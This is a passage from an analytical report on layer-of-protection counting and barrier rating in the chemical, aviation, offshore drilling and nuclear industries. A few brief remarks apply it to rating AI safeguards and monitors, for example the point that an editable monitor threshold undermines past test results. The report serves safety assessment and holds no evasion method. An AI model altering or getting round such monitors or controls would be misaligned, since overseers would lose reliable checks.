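It is easy to overlook that a safeguard must be independent of the event that starts the scenario. If a power cut starts it, an electric pump cannot count as a safeguard. If an operator's mistake starts it, the analyst cannot assume that the same operator will notice and correct the mistake. A trip, which shuts equipment down automatically, cannot count if it shares a sensor with the control loop. When that sensor sticks at a low reading, the control loop keeps filling the tank and the trip does not activate. Chambers and Pearson found studies that counted a tank gauge's high-level alarm as a safeguard in a scenario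 that began with the failure of the gauge. After Buncefield, the advice to operators was to fit an automatic overfill system that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge, as set out in a draft paper by UKOPA (2008), a British association of pipeline operators.

As on the nuclear scale, two layers can depend on the same person. At a site that blended petrol, each tank had a gauge with an alarm and a separate float switch with a second alarm. The company counted these as two layers, but the same control-room operator appeared to respond to both alarms, so Chambers and colleagues concluded that one of them should not count.

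Adding a second person does not always make a check more reliable. In one procedure, a second operator measured the tank level by hand to confirm the first operator's gauge reading. The company assumed that each operator would make an error one time in 1,000 and multiplied the two rates to get a combined rate of one in a million. Specialists in human error told Chambers and Pearson that people who work together at the same site are likely to influence each other. According to the industry guidance, a second check may not reduce the error rate at all. The specialists also considered one in 1,000 a very low rate to assume without strong evidence, even for a single operator.

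#### Auditability and the later additions

Auditability means that somebody can test the layer periodically and show that it works. For equipment, this usually requires inspections and a record of failures. Bridges and Casarez ask for similar evidence for people. If a company claims that operators fail to respond only one time in ten, the operators must respond within the available time in at least 90% of recorded drills. A claim of one failure in 100 requires a 99% success rate. To show that with 95% confidence, a site would need about 300 drills in a row without a failure, which is probably more than most sites will run for one alarm.

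Two of the criteria in CCPS's list, integrity and reliability, concern how well the layer performs. Integrity means that its design and maintenance support the failure probability that the company claims. Reliability means that it is in service whenever the plant might need it and does not activate when it shouldn't. A trip that passes every bench test could still fail the reliability criterion if staff often bypass it during maintenance.

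The remaining two attributes protect a layer between tests. Access security means locks, passwords or other controls prevent unauthorised changes, such as raising the level at which a trip activates. Management of change means the company reviews and documents every authorised change before making it. A safeguard that passed its test in January may have a different setting by March, so without these two controls an inspector has little reason to trust the January result. The same problem would arise with an AI monitor if any engineer could edit its threshold.

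#### Training, signs and inspections

Training and emergency procedures are safeguards, but they do not stop a particular accident on their own. One company in the British sample multiplied its estimated accident frequency by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together, these factors made accidents look ten times rarer, as if the site had another layer of protection. Chambers and colleagues said the company should remove both factors.

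Training still makes operators more likely to respond correctly to an alarm, but the failure probability for that response already includes this benefit. Similarly, a sign that reminds drivers to check the tank level cannot detect a rising level or close a valve. If it makes oversized deliveries less frequent, that effect belongs in the estimate of how often initiating events occur.

The tests can also exclude measures that work. Inspecting pipes for corrosion can prevent a leak, but Kazarians and Busby note that most inspections do not qualify as layers. Most serious corrosion scenarios therefore fail LOPA, even at plants where inspection and maintenance may be enough. Kazarians and Busby suggest a qualitative judgement or a full quantitative analysis for such cases. A count of zero can mean that the plant has no protection or that its protection does not qualify under LOPA.

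### Should a partly dependent layer get partial credit?

Two layers are often only partly independent. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes layers as "almost" independent when they use the same electricity, air or cooling water, share a component, or stand in the same place, where one fire could destroy both. Under the strict rule, the analyst counts such a pair as one layer.

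Jin and Summers (2016), in *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, object that the strict rule is too pessimistic because it treats a layer that shares a component with another as preventing no accidents, when it still prevents some. They agree that treating the two layers as fully independent can be too optimistic. They distinguish such layers from "pseudo-independent" ones, which have separate components but could fail from a common cause. In their example of a long-distance gas pipeline, they draw a fault tree for each layer, which traces the component failures that would disable it, and solve the trees together so that a shared valve is counted once instead of twice.

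How much this matters depends on which part the layers share. Suppose two layers have separate sensors but rely on the same valve. The table compares three combinations of invented failure probabilities.

| Shared valve fails | Each sensor fails | Treated as two independent layers | Strict rule, one layer | Actual chance that both layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.109 | 0.020 |
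| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.190 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.109 | 0.100 |

In the first row, the valve is much more reliable than the sensors, so the strict rule overstates the pair's chance of failure by a factor of more than five, and counting two layers is more accurate. In the last row, the valve is much less reliable than the sensors, so the strict rule is almost exactly right, and counting two layers would underestimate the chance of failure by a factor of eight. The middle row also fits two alarms with one operator, if the equipment and the operator each fail one time in ten and an operator who misses the first alarm also misses the second.

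*Quantifying the Conditional Dependencies between Layers of Protections in Event Tree Analysis* (2021) expresses the same idea through conditional probabilities. The analyst uses the chance that the second layer fails given that the first has failed, instead of the second layer's ordinary failure probability. For the pairs in the table, that chance is 0.18 in the first row, 0.57 in the second and 0.92 in the third. The second layer therefore deserves most of its credit in the first row and almost none in the last.

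Partial credit is more accurate when the failure probabilities are known, but obtaining them takes much of the work that LOPA was meant to avoid. Some rules already allow limited partial credit. Chambers and Pearson report that IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry, suggests accepting a shared component if it is much less likely to fail than the rest of each layer. They add that this could be hard to show, especially for systematic failures such as design errors, which a component's failure rate does not include. Bridges and Casarez allow an ordinary control system to count twice in one scenario under specific conditions.

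The strict rule is the safer choice for a company designing a plant, since the worst result is an unnecessary safeguard, but it works less well for rating a finding. Suppose an inspector finds that one of the two sensors in the first row of the table is broken. Under the strict rule the plant still has one layer, but the chance that nothing stops the accident has risen from 0.020 to 0.109. An assessor who uses the strict rule should therefore record the broken sensor as well as the count.

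### How often do credited layers fall short?

The British reviews suggest that mistakes are common, though they do not give an error rate for the industry. Chambers and colleagues found that many of the 15 studies failed to show that their layers were independent, often because two layers appeared to use the same level sensor or controller. Five of the seven studies they describe in detail had a problem of this kind. In two, the layers shared a controller; in another two, they depended on the same operator; and in the last, they had "too many common components to be effective". The sample is small, and the reviewers worked from the companies' documents without visiting the sites, so some apparent problems may have been poor descriptions of sound equipment.

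Eleven of the 15 sites relied on two alarms that both needed an operator to act. The alarms look like two layers on a diagram, but the reviewers found that operators commonly had to respond to alarms while also running the transfer. Consultants carried out many of the studies, so inexperience alone does not explain the errors.

The failure probabilities were often as poorly supported as the claims of independence. All 15 studies used values from tables in the standard without adequately justifying them for the site. Several also used a failure probability below one in ten for ordinary control systems, which IEC 61511 does not allow, however good a company's own data are. One company calculated that its site would have an explosion about once in 2,600 years. When the reviewers substituted more realistic figures for the layers and the conditional modifiers, they got once in 125 years. That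 frequency may be too high, because the reviewers thought the company had overestimated how often its staff made mistakes.

Conditional modifiers led to double counting too. Some companies argued that few people worked on site, so there would probably be nobody nearby during an explosion. They then used the same low staffing to lower the estimated chance that someone nearby would die.

By the second review, the industry had detailed guidance, and Chambers and Pearson saw more supporting evidence in some studies. They still found shared operators and valves, incomplete alarm layers and informal cross-checks that did not meet the guidance. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010) also reports that, over more than 15 years of work with LOPA, analysts and the people who install and operate the layers were often confused about the required attributes.

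These reviews mostly test what companies wrote, and there is less evidence on how layers perform in service. One useful figure concerns relief valves, many of which have a manual valve next to them so that staff can isolate them for maintenance. The relief valve cannot work while the manual valve is closed. Citing site data, the process safety consultants Bridges and Casarez put the chance that someone has left the manual valve closed at between 1% and 4%. A relief valve that would otherwise fail one time in 100 then fails between two and five times in 100, so the usual credit of 0.01 is not valid. They argue that similar errors can also make the most reliable classes of automatic shutdown system perform no better than the lowest class, because a bypass left open defeats any number of duplicate sensors.

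A company's own list of layers is therefore a poor starting point for an inspector rating a finding. If the cutoff on a tank is broken and the company says two layers remain, the inspector should check which sensors, controllers, valves and operators those layers need, and whether anyone has left a manual valve closed.

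## How do aviation, drilling and nuclear fuel plants rate what is left?

LOPA deals with unequal layers by giving each one a failure probability, which someone has to find and defend. Three other fields avoid that calculation for individual cases. European aviation authorities give a fixed weight to each type of "barrier", the usual word in aviation and drilling for a safeguard that might count as a layer. Norwegian oil companies grade the condition of two barriers. The operators of American nuclear fuel plants check whether one further mishap could cause an accident.

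### Weighted barriers in aviation

Since January 2021, authorities in the European Union have used the European Risk Classification Scheme to rate occurrences such as near collisions. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), the assessor rates the risk of an occurrence, whatever its actual outcome.

The rating is a letter followed by a digit. The letter shows the severity of the worst *likely* accident, whereas the nuclear event scale uses the worst physically possible one. The letter is X if more than 100 people could have died, S for 20 to 100 deaths, M for 2 to 19, I for a single death, and E if the accident could have caused only injuries.

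The digit comes from the barriers, which the Commission lists in a fixed order. The assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the accident and any later ones that could still have worked. Earlier barriers do not count because they failed to stop the problem. The assessor takes the barriers that count, adds their weights, halves the total and rounds up. The table shows the result for a near collision in the air that could have killed more than 100 people, assuming every later barrier was still in place.

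| Barrier that stopped the accident | Its weight | Total weight left | Rating | Numerical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and maintenance | 5 | 17 | X9, green | 0.001 |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 | 12 | X6, green | 1 |
| 3. Regulations and procedures | 3 | 10 | X5, green | 10 |
| 4. Human awareness and action | 2 | 7 | X4, yellow | 100 |
| 5. Warning systems | 3 | 5 | X3, yellow | 1,000 |
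| 6. Late recovery | 1 | 2 | X1, red | 100,000 |
| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 | 1 | X1, red | 100,000 |

An eighth barrier, also with a weight of 1, applies only to low-energy accidents such as damage on the ground. Green means low risk, yellow elevated risk and red high risk. Every green rating has a numerical value of 10 or less, and every red rating has a value of at least 5,000. Authorities can add up the values to compare groups of occurrences.

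Suppose two airliners, each with more than 100 passengers, are climbing towards the same point. The controller misses the conflict, but the pilots avoid each other by following instructions from their cockpit alarms, so barrier 5 stops the accident. If the pilots could also have seen each other and swerved, and luck might still have kept the aircraft apart, the total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and the rating is X3. An accident with only minor injuries rates E0, which has the same numerical value of 1,000.

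In thick cloud, the pilots could not have swerved in time, so the total falls to 4 and the rating becomes X2, which is red and worth ten times as much. The colour changes because of the assessor's opinion of a barrier that never had to act and has the lowest weight on the list. It is also odd to give luck any weight, since an inspector cannot test it or ask anyone to maintain it.

The scheme suits events better than findings. Suppose maintenance staff discover that the collision alarm on a parked airliner does not work. On a literal reading of the rules, barrier 1 has stopped the problem and every later barrier except the alarm remains. The total is 14, which gives a green rating of X7, even if the aircraft flew for months without a working alarm.

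The European scheme follows the core principles of an older method, Event Risk Classification, according to *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2021), a presentation from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. Safety specialists from airlines and other organisations began developing the older method in 2007. They formed the ARMS Working Group (2008), which complained that existing methods counted frequency twice and relied on very subjective guesses about what might have happened. In guidance on the method, ICAO (2024) explains that the assessor picks the most credible accident and then judges how effective the remaining barriers were, instead of estimating the accident's probability.

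An assessor who judges effectiveness directly can rate one strong barrier above three weak ones. But the working group had listed the effectiveness of barriers as hard to estimate, and a single overall judgement gives an operator little to check or contest. The European weights make the reasoning visible. However, the regulation does not show how they were derived, so an operator cannot learn from it why a warning system is worth three times as much as a late recovery.

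### Two barriers in an oil well

Norwegian oil companies rate the condition of a well, so they can give a rating without an event. The regulations require at least two independent barriers, as Havtil, the national safety regulator, explains in *Updated status for temporarily abandoned wells*. An industry standard, NORSOK D-010, gives the details. Companies report each well's status against these requirements using the four colours in Offshore Norge's guideline 117, *Recommended Guidelines for Well Integrity* (2017).

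Each barrier is an envelope around the oil and gas, made of several parts. In Offshore Norge's sample drawing, the primary barrier has seven parts, including the pipe that carries the oil and a safety valve inside the well. The secondary barrier has six, including steel casing and the "Christmas tree", the stack of valves on top of the well. These thirteen parts count as only two layers, because one leaking part can defeat a whole barrier.

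| Colour | State of the two barriers | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Both intact, with minor problems at most | No repair |
| Yellow | One degraded, the other intact | Operation may continue |
| Orange | One failed and the other intact, or a single failure could cause a leak to the surface | Repair or other measures before normal operation, usually not urgent |
| Red | One failed and the other degraded or unverified, or a leak to the surface | Immediate action |

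Counting layers alone would give two for green and yellow wells, and one for orange wells and most red ones. The colours therefore add information about quality, but don't put a number on it. They also reflect the well's present state, so a repair can restore the rating. If the safety valve inside the well fails, the well can be green again once the operator installs a suitable valve or plug that does the same job.

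The colours do not reflect how serious a well failure would be. Offshore Norge compares two wells that each have one barrier left, a high-rate gas well under a staffed platform and a water injection well on the seabed. Both are orange if that barrier is intact, although a failure of the gas well would be far more dangerous. Offshore Norge therefore tells companies that the colours do not replace a risk assessment.

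According to Havtil, the number of temporarily abandoned wells, which companies have stopped using but not permanently plugged, fell from 268 in 2020 to 227 in May 2022. Over the same period, the number in the orange and red categories fell from 24 to 17, or from 9% to 7.5% of the total. These totals do not show whether companies repaired the orange and red wells or plugged them permanently. Havtil's *Knowledge acquisition for temporarily plugged and abandoned wells* reports a 2024 survey that also included inactive production wells. Their inclusion accounts for most of the increase in reported wells that year and makes comparison with the earlier figures difficult.

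### Two unlikely changes at a fuel plant

Nuclear fuel plants handle enriched uranium. If enough of it collects in the wrong shape, or mixes with water, a chain reaction can start and give nearby workers a fatal dose of radiation. Under the *double contingency principle*, a chain reaction must be impossible unless at least two unlikely, independent changes in conditions happen at the same time. Suppose a plant limits how much uranium powder goes into a container and keeps water pipes out of the room. The process meets the principle if an overfilled container and a flood are both unlikely, neither makes the other more likely, and neither alone can start a chain reaction.

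The principle sets the number of changes needed for an accident, which can differ from the number of controls. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Bulletin 91-01, Supplement 1* (1993), a plant operator asked about a work station that had lost four of its six controls. The NRC answered that the operator did not have to report the loss if the station still satisfied the principle. It added that several controls may make up a single barrier. For example, a plant that relies on sampling has to take two samples.

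In 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a simpler count for emergency reports. Under an earlier version of its *Appendix A to Part 70*, operators had to report within one hour if no control remained to prevent a chain reaction, or if only one control had remained for more than eight hours. Only controls listed in the plant's safety analysis counted.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) abolished the "only one left" rule from January 2015, after a petition from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. In *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material* (2014), the NRC called the rule "overly restrictive" and said it was not based on risk. Most events reported under it would still reach the NRC within 24 hours under another rule. The others would be of fairly low significance if the plant still met its safety requirements, and some might be conditions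 the plant's design allowed.

Relying on a single control can be normal if the control is strong enough. In a set of slides, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff listed one passive control with no credible way to fail as an arrangement that could meet the safety requirements. A tank too narrow to sustain a chain reaction might be an example. The staff also warned that some pairs of controls the NRC had accepted in the past might not meet the requirements.

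The current *Appendix A to Part 70*, in the government's online eCFR, still requires a report within one hour if no control remains. If a plant loses only some controls, the operator must report it within 24 hours, but only if the plant no longer meets its safety requirements. This is a better test of risk than the old count, but the operator needs a trustworthy analysis of what the remaining controls can do. AI developers have no such analysis, so the old rule, which needed only a list of controls and a clock, may be a more useful model for them.

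The US Department of Energy oversees its own nuclear sites. Its *DOE O 232.2A* (2017) similarly requires contractors to make a high-level report if no documented control is left, or if losing one more would make a chain reaction possible. In August 2025, the department's Office of Nuclear Energy replaced this order for its own facilities with *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025), in which the only criterion specific to chain reactions is that one has occurred. Contractors must still report important safety equipment that cannot perform its function.

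### What if nobody knows whether a barrier works?

If an inspector finds one of two barriers broken and nobody has verified the other, aviation, drilling and nuclear fuel plants would treat the second barrier very differently.

In European aviation, a barrier gets its full weight if the assessor marks it "remaining known" or "remaining assumed", and no weight if the assessor marks it "failed assumed". The regulation has no rule for choosing between the two assumptions. Giving full weight to barriers that are only assumed to remain makes it easier to rate reports with missing details, but a barrier could get the same weight at an airline that never tested it as at one that tested it every week.

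A Norwegian well in this condition is rated red. It would be rated orange if tests had shown that the second barrier was intact, so the company has a good reason to test.

Fuel plants also have to assume the worst. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FCSS Interim Staff Guidance-12, Revision 1* describes a plant that had calibrated a gas detector with expired test gas. No gas had leaked, but the operator had to assume that the detector had been degraded since its last test. The plant could not meet its safety requirements without the detector, so the operator reported the problem. Later work showed that the detector would have functioned, and the operator withdrew the report. The caution created some paperwork, but that seems much better than relying on a detector that doesn't work.

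The rules for wells and fuel plants are better for rating findings because they put the burden of proof on the company, which is in the best position to run the test. The choice of rule would matter a great deal for AI, where an inspector may often find a safeguard that nobody has tested under realistic conditions.

### What if one cause could defeat both barriers?

The European aviation scheme has no adjustment for shared causes. If the pilots in the near collision had spotted the other aircraft, the total would have been 7. Six of those points would have come from awareness, the response to an alarm and late recovery, all of which can depend on the same two pilots. An analyst using LOPA would probably not count the same people as three separate safeguards.

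Offshore Norge requires "sufficient independence" between a well's two barriers. If they share a part, the operator must analyse the risk and reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. A well is orange if a single failure could cause a leak to the surface, so a well whose two barriers both depend on one part should get the same colour as a well with one barrier.

Offshore Norge has a milder rule for causes that threaten both barriers but haven't disabled either. Scale, corrosion or wax can damage both the safety valve inside the well and the valves on top. If there is a considerable risk of this, the well can be rated no better than yellow, even if it has never leaked and every part passes its tests. This one-colour downgrade from green resembles the one-level increase for common-cause failures on the nuclear event scale, but an inspector can apply the well rule before anything has failed.

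Double contingency by definition requires independent changes, so two changes with the same cause do not satisfy it. The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3007-2007* (2007) adds a practical check. A process does not meet the principle if a chain reaction is credible and the plant controls only one physical quantity, such as the mass of uranium. A second limit on mass would not help, however carefully staff enforced it. The check is easy to apply because it requires no estimate of how closely two controls are linked, but it could miss a shared cause, such as one badly trained worker responsible for both the mass of uranium and the amount of water.

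### Do assessors apply the ratings consistently?

There appears to be little published research on whether these ratings predict accidents, or whether two assessors would give the same case the same rating. Most of the available evidence is about disagreements over the rules.

Offshore Norge lets each company set its own acceptance criteria, including how much a barrier may leak, so two companies could give the same well different colours. *AkerBP Well Integrity Quadrant*, an undated presentation by the Norwegian oil company Aker BP, listed the need for a standard process and a common language among the challenges of using Offshore Norge's guideline with NORSOK D-010. The company wanted everyone in Norway to handle wells in the same way, which suggests that they did not yet do so.

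The NRC had a similar problem with fuel plants, where conflicting interpretations of the reporting rules had led operators to leave some events unreported. NRC staff met industry representatives in June 2007 to discuss these interpretations. The staff had also seen inconsistent reports and compiled a list of disputed points from actual events. Although these plants had written safety analyses that named the controls for each accident sequence, operators still disagreed with the regulator about which losses to report.

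## Is a layer count really free of probability?

An assessor who counts layers doesn't have to estimate the chance of an accident, but the definition of a layer usually already includes a probability. On the nuclear event scale, a layer is assumed to fail about once in every 100 times it is needed, so each one represents a hundredfold reduction in the chance of harm.

With *n* independent layers of this kind left against an event that happens *f* times a year, the LOPA formula becomes

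*F = f × 0.01ⁿ*

Taking logarithms gives

*−log₁₀ F = −log₁₀ f + 2n*

Each extra layer adds 2 to the right-hand side. Counting layers is therefore the same as adding the logarithms of their failure probabilities, provided that every layer is equally likely to fail.

The event scale's rating table fits this reading. Moving down a band of consequences changes the rating about as much as adding a layer does. Each of the two lower bands covers two levels, or a factor of about 100 in severity. An assessor who multiplied the chance of an accident by its severity would find much the same trade-off, whether or not the IAEA designed the table this way.

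### Rating a reactor finding by addition

From 2000 to 2012, NRC inspectors could rate findings at running reactors by adding small whole numbers, which the NRC explicitly treated as logarithms. The NRC's *Determining the Significance of Reactor Inspection Findings for At-Power Situations* (2004) describes three phases. Inspectors first used screening questions to set aside findings of very low significance. They then assessed the rest using worksheets written for each plant, and specialists could follow up with a fuller risk analysis.

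Each worksheet covered one initiating event and listed the *sequences* that could follow it, meaning the combinations of failed safeguards that would end in damage to the reactor's fuel. The inspector scored every sequence that the finding affected:

*Score = initiating event likelihood + remaining mitigation credit + recovery credit*

All three terms are negative logarithms, so a higher score means a lower risk. A score of 6 stands for roughly one chance in a million.

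The first term depends on how often the initiating event happens and how long the fault lasted. If the fault lasted more than 30 days, an unplanned reactor shutdown scores 1, a loss of grid power scores 2 and a large pipe break scores 5. The inspector adds 1 if the fault lasted between 3 and 30 days, and 2 if it lasted less than 3 days. If nobody knows when the fault began, the inspector assumes it existed for half the time since the equipment last passed a test.

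The second term gives credit for the safeguards that still work. A "train" is a set of pumps, valves and other equipment that can perform a whole safety function, so it is close to what other industries call a layer.

| What remains | Assumed failure probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| One train driven by steam | 0.1 | 1 |
| One ordinary train | 0.01 | 2 |
| Several trains that one cause could disable | 0.001 | 3 |
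| Two diverse trains that no common cause is thought to threaten | 0.0001 | 4 |
| A major action by operators | 0.5 to 0.0005 | 1, 2 or 3 |

An ordinary train has the same failure probability as a layer on the nuclear event scale. The third row gets a credit of 3 regardless of the number of trains, because a shared cause can make them all fail together. If a function needs both equipment and an operator, the inspector uses the lower of the two credits. Equipment that fails one time in 1,000 and an operator who fails one time in 100 together fail about 1.1 times in 100, so the operator's credit of 2 is close enough.

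Recovery adds 1 if operators could repair or restart the failed equipment after the initiating event. They must have enough time, be able to reach the equipment, have everything they need ready to use, and have practised a written procedure in similar conditions.

The credits for people are whole numbers, which makes the evidence behind them look stronger than it is. The NRC acknowledged that risk experts did not generally agree on a method for estimating human error.

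### One broken pump

Suppose a maintenance mistake disables a pump at a boiling water reactor for 60 days. It is one of two steam-driven pumps that can force water into the reactor at high pressure, and either one is enough. The NRC provides a generic worksheet for an unplanned shutdown at this type of reactor.

In the most important sequence, the reactor shuts down and its normal water supply fails. Neither steam-driven pump works, and the operators fail to lower the pressure enough for other pumps to take over.

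| Condition | Shutdown | Normal water supply | Steam-driven pumps | Lowering the pressure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing broken | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| One pump broken | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Both pumps broken | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The broken pump lowers the score from 8 to 7, which means the sequence is about ten times as likely. The inspector can treat the new score as the increase in risk, because one in ten million minus one in 100 million is roughly one in ten million. If the operators could have restarted the pump in time, recovery would add 1 and bring the score back to 8.

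In a second sequence on the worksheet that also involves the steam-driven pumps, the operators lower the pressure but the low-pressure pumps fail. The score drops from 12 to 11, and the sequence adds almost nothing to the risk.

The inspector then scores the pump on the worksheets for other initiating events, such as a loss of grid power, and combines all the results with a counting rule. Three sequences with the same score count as one sequence with a score one lower. The inspector starts with the 9s and works down, ignoring any remainder. In one of the NRC's examples, a finding affects seven sequences that score 8 and one that scores 7. The seven 8s count as two 7s. With the existing 7, that makes three 7s, which count as one 6.

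The lowest score after this step determines the colour. A 4 is Red, a 5 is Yellow, a 6 is White, and anything higher is Green. On the shutdown worksheet alone, the broken pump is Green. It would be White if two other sequences also scored 7. The worksheets left out fires, floods and earthquakes, which the NRC had found could make the risk up to ten times higher. A specialist therefore had to consider these hazards if the result was 7 or lower, even though a 7 is Green.

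The NRC's *Technical Basis for At Power Significance Determination Process* explains why the rule needs three sequences rather than ten, even though each step in the score is a factor of ten. A sequence scoring 5 stands for a probability of about 3.3 in 100,000, so three of them add up to about one in 10,000. Staff chose 3.3 by comparing worksheet sequences with those in full risk models. It is also close to 3.2, the approximate midpoint of a factor-of-ten range on a logarithmic scale.

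An inspector could fill in all of this without knowing probability theory. The probabilities were already in the tables, and every plant got the same credit for the same type of equipment, regardless of its own failure record. The NRC considered this an advantage because it kept disputes over uncertain data out of the ratings.

### How accurate were the worksheets?

The NRC could check the worksheets because every plant also had a full probabilistic risk assessment. Staff assumed a component had been broken for a year, rated it with the worksheets, and compared the resulting colour with the one the plant's own model implied. They tested at least one component from each system, along with the operator actions, and revised the worksheets based on the results.

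Staff designed the worksheets to err towards overestimating risk. A Green result normally closed the case, so nobody would have caught an underestimate. An overestimate did less harm because findings that came out White, Yellow or Red normally went to a specialist for a more detailed analysis.

The comparison went largely as intended. The NRC reported that the worksheets overestimated some risks and that underestimates were "relatively few". The overestimates were largest where several backups remained. Each plant's notebook of worksheets listed the mismatches and explained every underestimate, as well as any overestimate by a factor of 100 or more. But the notebooks were not public in 2004, so it was hard for outsiders to work out an error rate.

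The method was weakest when several things were broken at once. The NRC warned that inspectors could then underestimate the risk, because simple worksheets did not capture all the ways systems depend on each other. During maintenance, staff often take several pieces of equipment out of service together. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), an early task group found that the worksheets were not detailed enough for this and that the screening questions could wrongly rate a risky combination Green. The NRC developed a separate procedure for such cases.

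The 2004 rules also rated each deficiency with an unrelated cause separately, as if the others did not exist. Suppose a plant has three layers and an inspector finds two of them broken for unrelated reasons. Each finding would count as leaving two layers, although the plant had only one. This is a fair way to judge each mistake by the operator, but it understates how close the plant was to an accident. However, the NRC also required staff to document the combined risk.

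### Why the NRC stopped using them

As operators modified their plants and updated their risk models, the worksheets became less accurate. Rather than revise every notebook, the NRC moved to software that runs a regularly updated risk model of each plant. *The Significance Determination Process for Findings At-Power* (2020), the procedure that replaced the worksheets, dates the change to 19 June 2012. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020) says that the new models represent individual components, whereas the worksheets represented only whole trains.

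The worksheets therefore depended on full risk models twice, first to set and check the numbers and later to show that the numbers were out of date. Similar credits for AI safeguards would probably need revising even more often, since developers change their models and safeguards every few months.

Inspectors at running reactors still begin with simple questions, some of which resemble a count. For example, a finding needs a detailed evaluation if two separate safety systems were out of action for more than 24 hours. This limit also relies on probability. The NRC based it on its analysts' judgement and supported it with calculations for two plants, where losing a diesel generator and a cooling water pump together could push a finding above Green in only three days.

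The worksheets for reactors in shutdown lasted longer. The NRC's *Phase 2 Significance Determination Process Template for PWR During Shutdown*, which covers pressurised-water reactors, took effect on 1 March 2020 and still used likelihoods, credits and a counting rule. It is unclear whether this version is still in force.

The shutdown template was for risk specialists rather than ordinary inspectors, and they had instructions to watch for sequences that depended mainly on operators. Adding up the credits for several human actions could imply a lower chance of error than the NRC recommended in its own handbooks. Specialists could drop the template and do a full analysis if they thought its risk estimate was wrong. If operators lacked the instrument readings they needed for an action, the specialist had to subtract 2 from the credit for that action, which multiplies the estimated chance of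 failure by 100.

### Are layers valuable in their own right?

The case so far treats a layer as a rough substitute for a probability. Many nuclear engineers would object that safety layers exist because probability estimates may be wrong.

*On the Role of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informed Regulation* (Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1999) describes two schools of thought. "Structuralists" treat defence in depth as a requirement in its own right. They ask what would happen if each barrier failed, and require something behind it. They keep this requirement even when the calculated risk is low, because a risk model includes only the accidents that somebody thought of. "Rationalists" first set a target for risk and estimate whether the plant meets it, then add layers to compensate for uncertainty in the estimate. They therefore require fewer layers where engineers understand the risk well.

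Sorensen and colleagues suggested a compromise that applies structuralist requirements to the overall design and rationalist reasoning to the details. A regulator might require every plant to be able to both prevent and contain an accident, but use risk estimates to decide how many pumps each system needs. The NRC's later history, *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (2016), shows that regulators have described defence in depth in different ways over several decades. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*, which covers findings that the agency's models do not, lists defence in depth and acceptable risk as separate principles.

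The two schools disagree most about a finding that hardly changes the calculated risk but leaves a single layer. Suppose a plant has two diverse trains that can each cool the fuel after a large pipe break, and an inspector finds that one has been broken for months. Losing that train lowers the score from 5 + 4 = 9 to 5 + 2 = 7, which is Green. The added risk is about one in ten million per year, yet only one train would be left to prevent fuel damage after a pipe break.

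A rationalist would accept the Green rating and then ask how wrong the estimate could be. The finding would become White only if the pipe break were ten times as likely as assumed. The NRC thought it unlikely that any plant's frequency of such breaks differed from the industry average by more than a factor of ten. A rationalist would probably give the repair a low priority, but without complete confidence.

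A structuralist would say that if a pipe breaks, the plant is one failure away from an accident, and that the estimate should not excuse this. The IAEA's layer table would give Level 3 here, and its method for operating reactors would give Level 1. The two methods also gave different ratings for the burst pipe in the turbine building.

For pipe breaks, the rationalist seems to have the better argument. Engineers understand how pipes fail, and the inspector probably has more urgent findings to pursue. Suppose another plant has only two steam-driven pumps left to deal with a loss of grid power. Its score is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is Red. It has more layers than the first plant, but the added risk is about 1,000 times as high. An inspectorate that went by the number of layers alone would send its staff to the wrong plant first.

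The structuralist has a stronger case when nobody can put even rough limits on how often the initiating event occurs. A rationalist then has no estimate to correct, and a missing layer may be the only evidence available. Frontier AI is closer to this situation. Still, the structuralist argument shows only that the layer should be restored, not how urgent the repair is or how to choose between two findings that each leave one layer.

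A regulator can use both views. Plant operators still had to enter the NRC's Green findings into their programmes for fixing problems.

### What can a count show without any probabilities?

Some comparisons need no probabilities. If an inspector finds that the alarm on the storage tank from earlier is broken, every situation that would have caused a spill with a working alarm would still cause one, and others might too, so the risk is at least as high as it was. This is true whatever the failure rates are, even if the safeguards share a cause of failure.

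The same reasoning can rank two findings, but only if they concern the same scenario and lasted equally long, and if every layer that remains in the worse finding also remains in the milder one. For example, losing both an alarm and a cutoff is at least as serious as losing the alarm alone. This reasoning gives no measure of the difference in seriousness, which could be close to zero if the cutoff would nearly always have failed along with another safeguard.

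Most comparisons are harder because the findings leave different layers in place. The NRC's credits show how a count can then rank findings in the wrong order. A system of several similar trains might count as one layer, with a failure probability of 0.001. A steam-driven pump backed up by an operator's repair might count as two layers, but the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, which is ten times as high.

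To rule out such reversals, the assessor needs to know that the layers are roughly equal. Suppose all the layers are independent and each has a failure probability between *a* and *b*. Having *m* layers left is certain to be worse than having *m* + 1 if

*bᵐ⁺¹ < aᵐ*

The left side is the chance of failure if the larger set contains the worst possible layers, and the right side is the chance if the smaller set contains the best. The limits below assume that the best layers fail one time in 100.

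| Comparison | The worst layer must fail less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 layer left or 2 | 10% of the time |
| 2 layers left or 3 | 4.6% of the time |
| 3 layers left or 4 | 3.2% of the time |

The condition gets stricter as the number of layers rises, because small differences in reliability multiply. A count is therefore most trustworthy when few layers remain, which is also when a rating matters most. An assessor can use this test without exact failure rates, but needs some evidence that no layer is much better or worse than the others.

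Comparing findings across different scenarios also requires that the initiating events be about equally frequent and the possible harm about equally bad. Otherwise, the assessor must allow for the differences separately, as the nuclear event scale does for harm.

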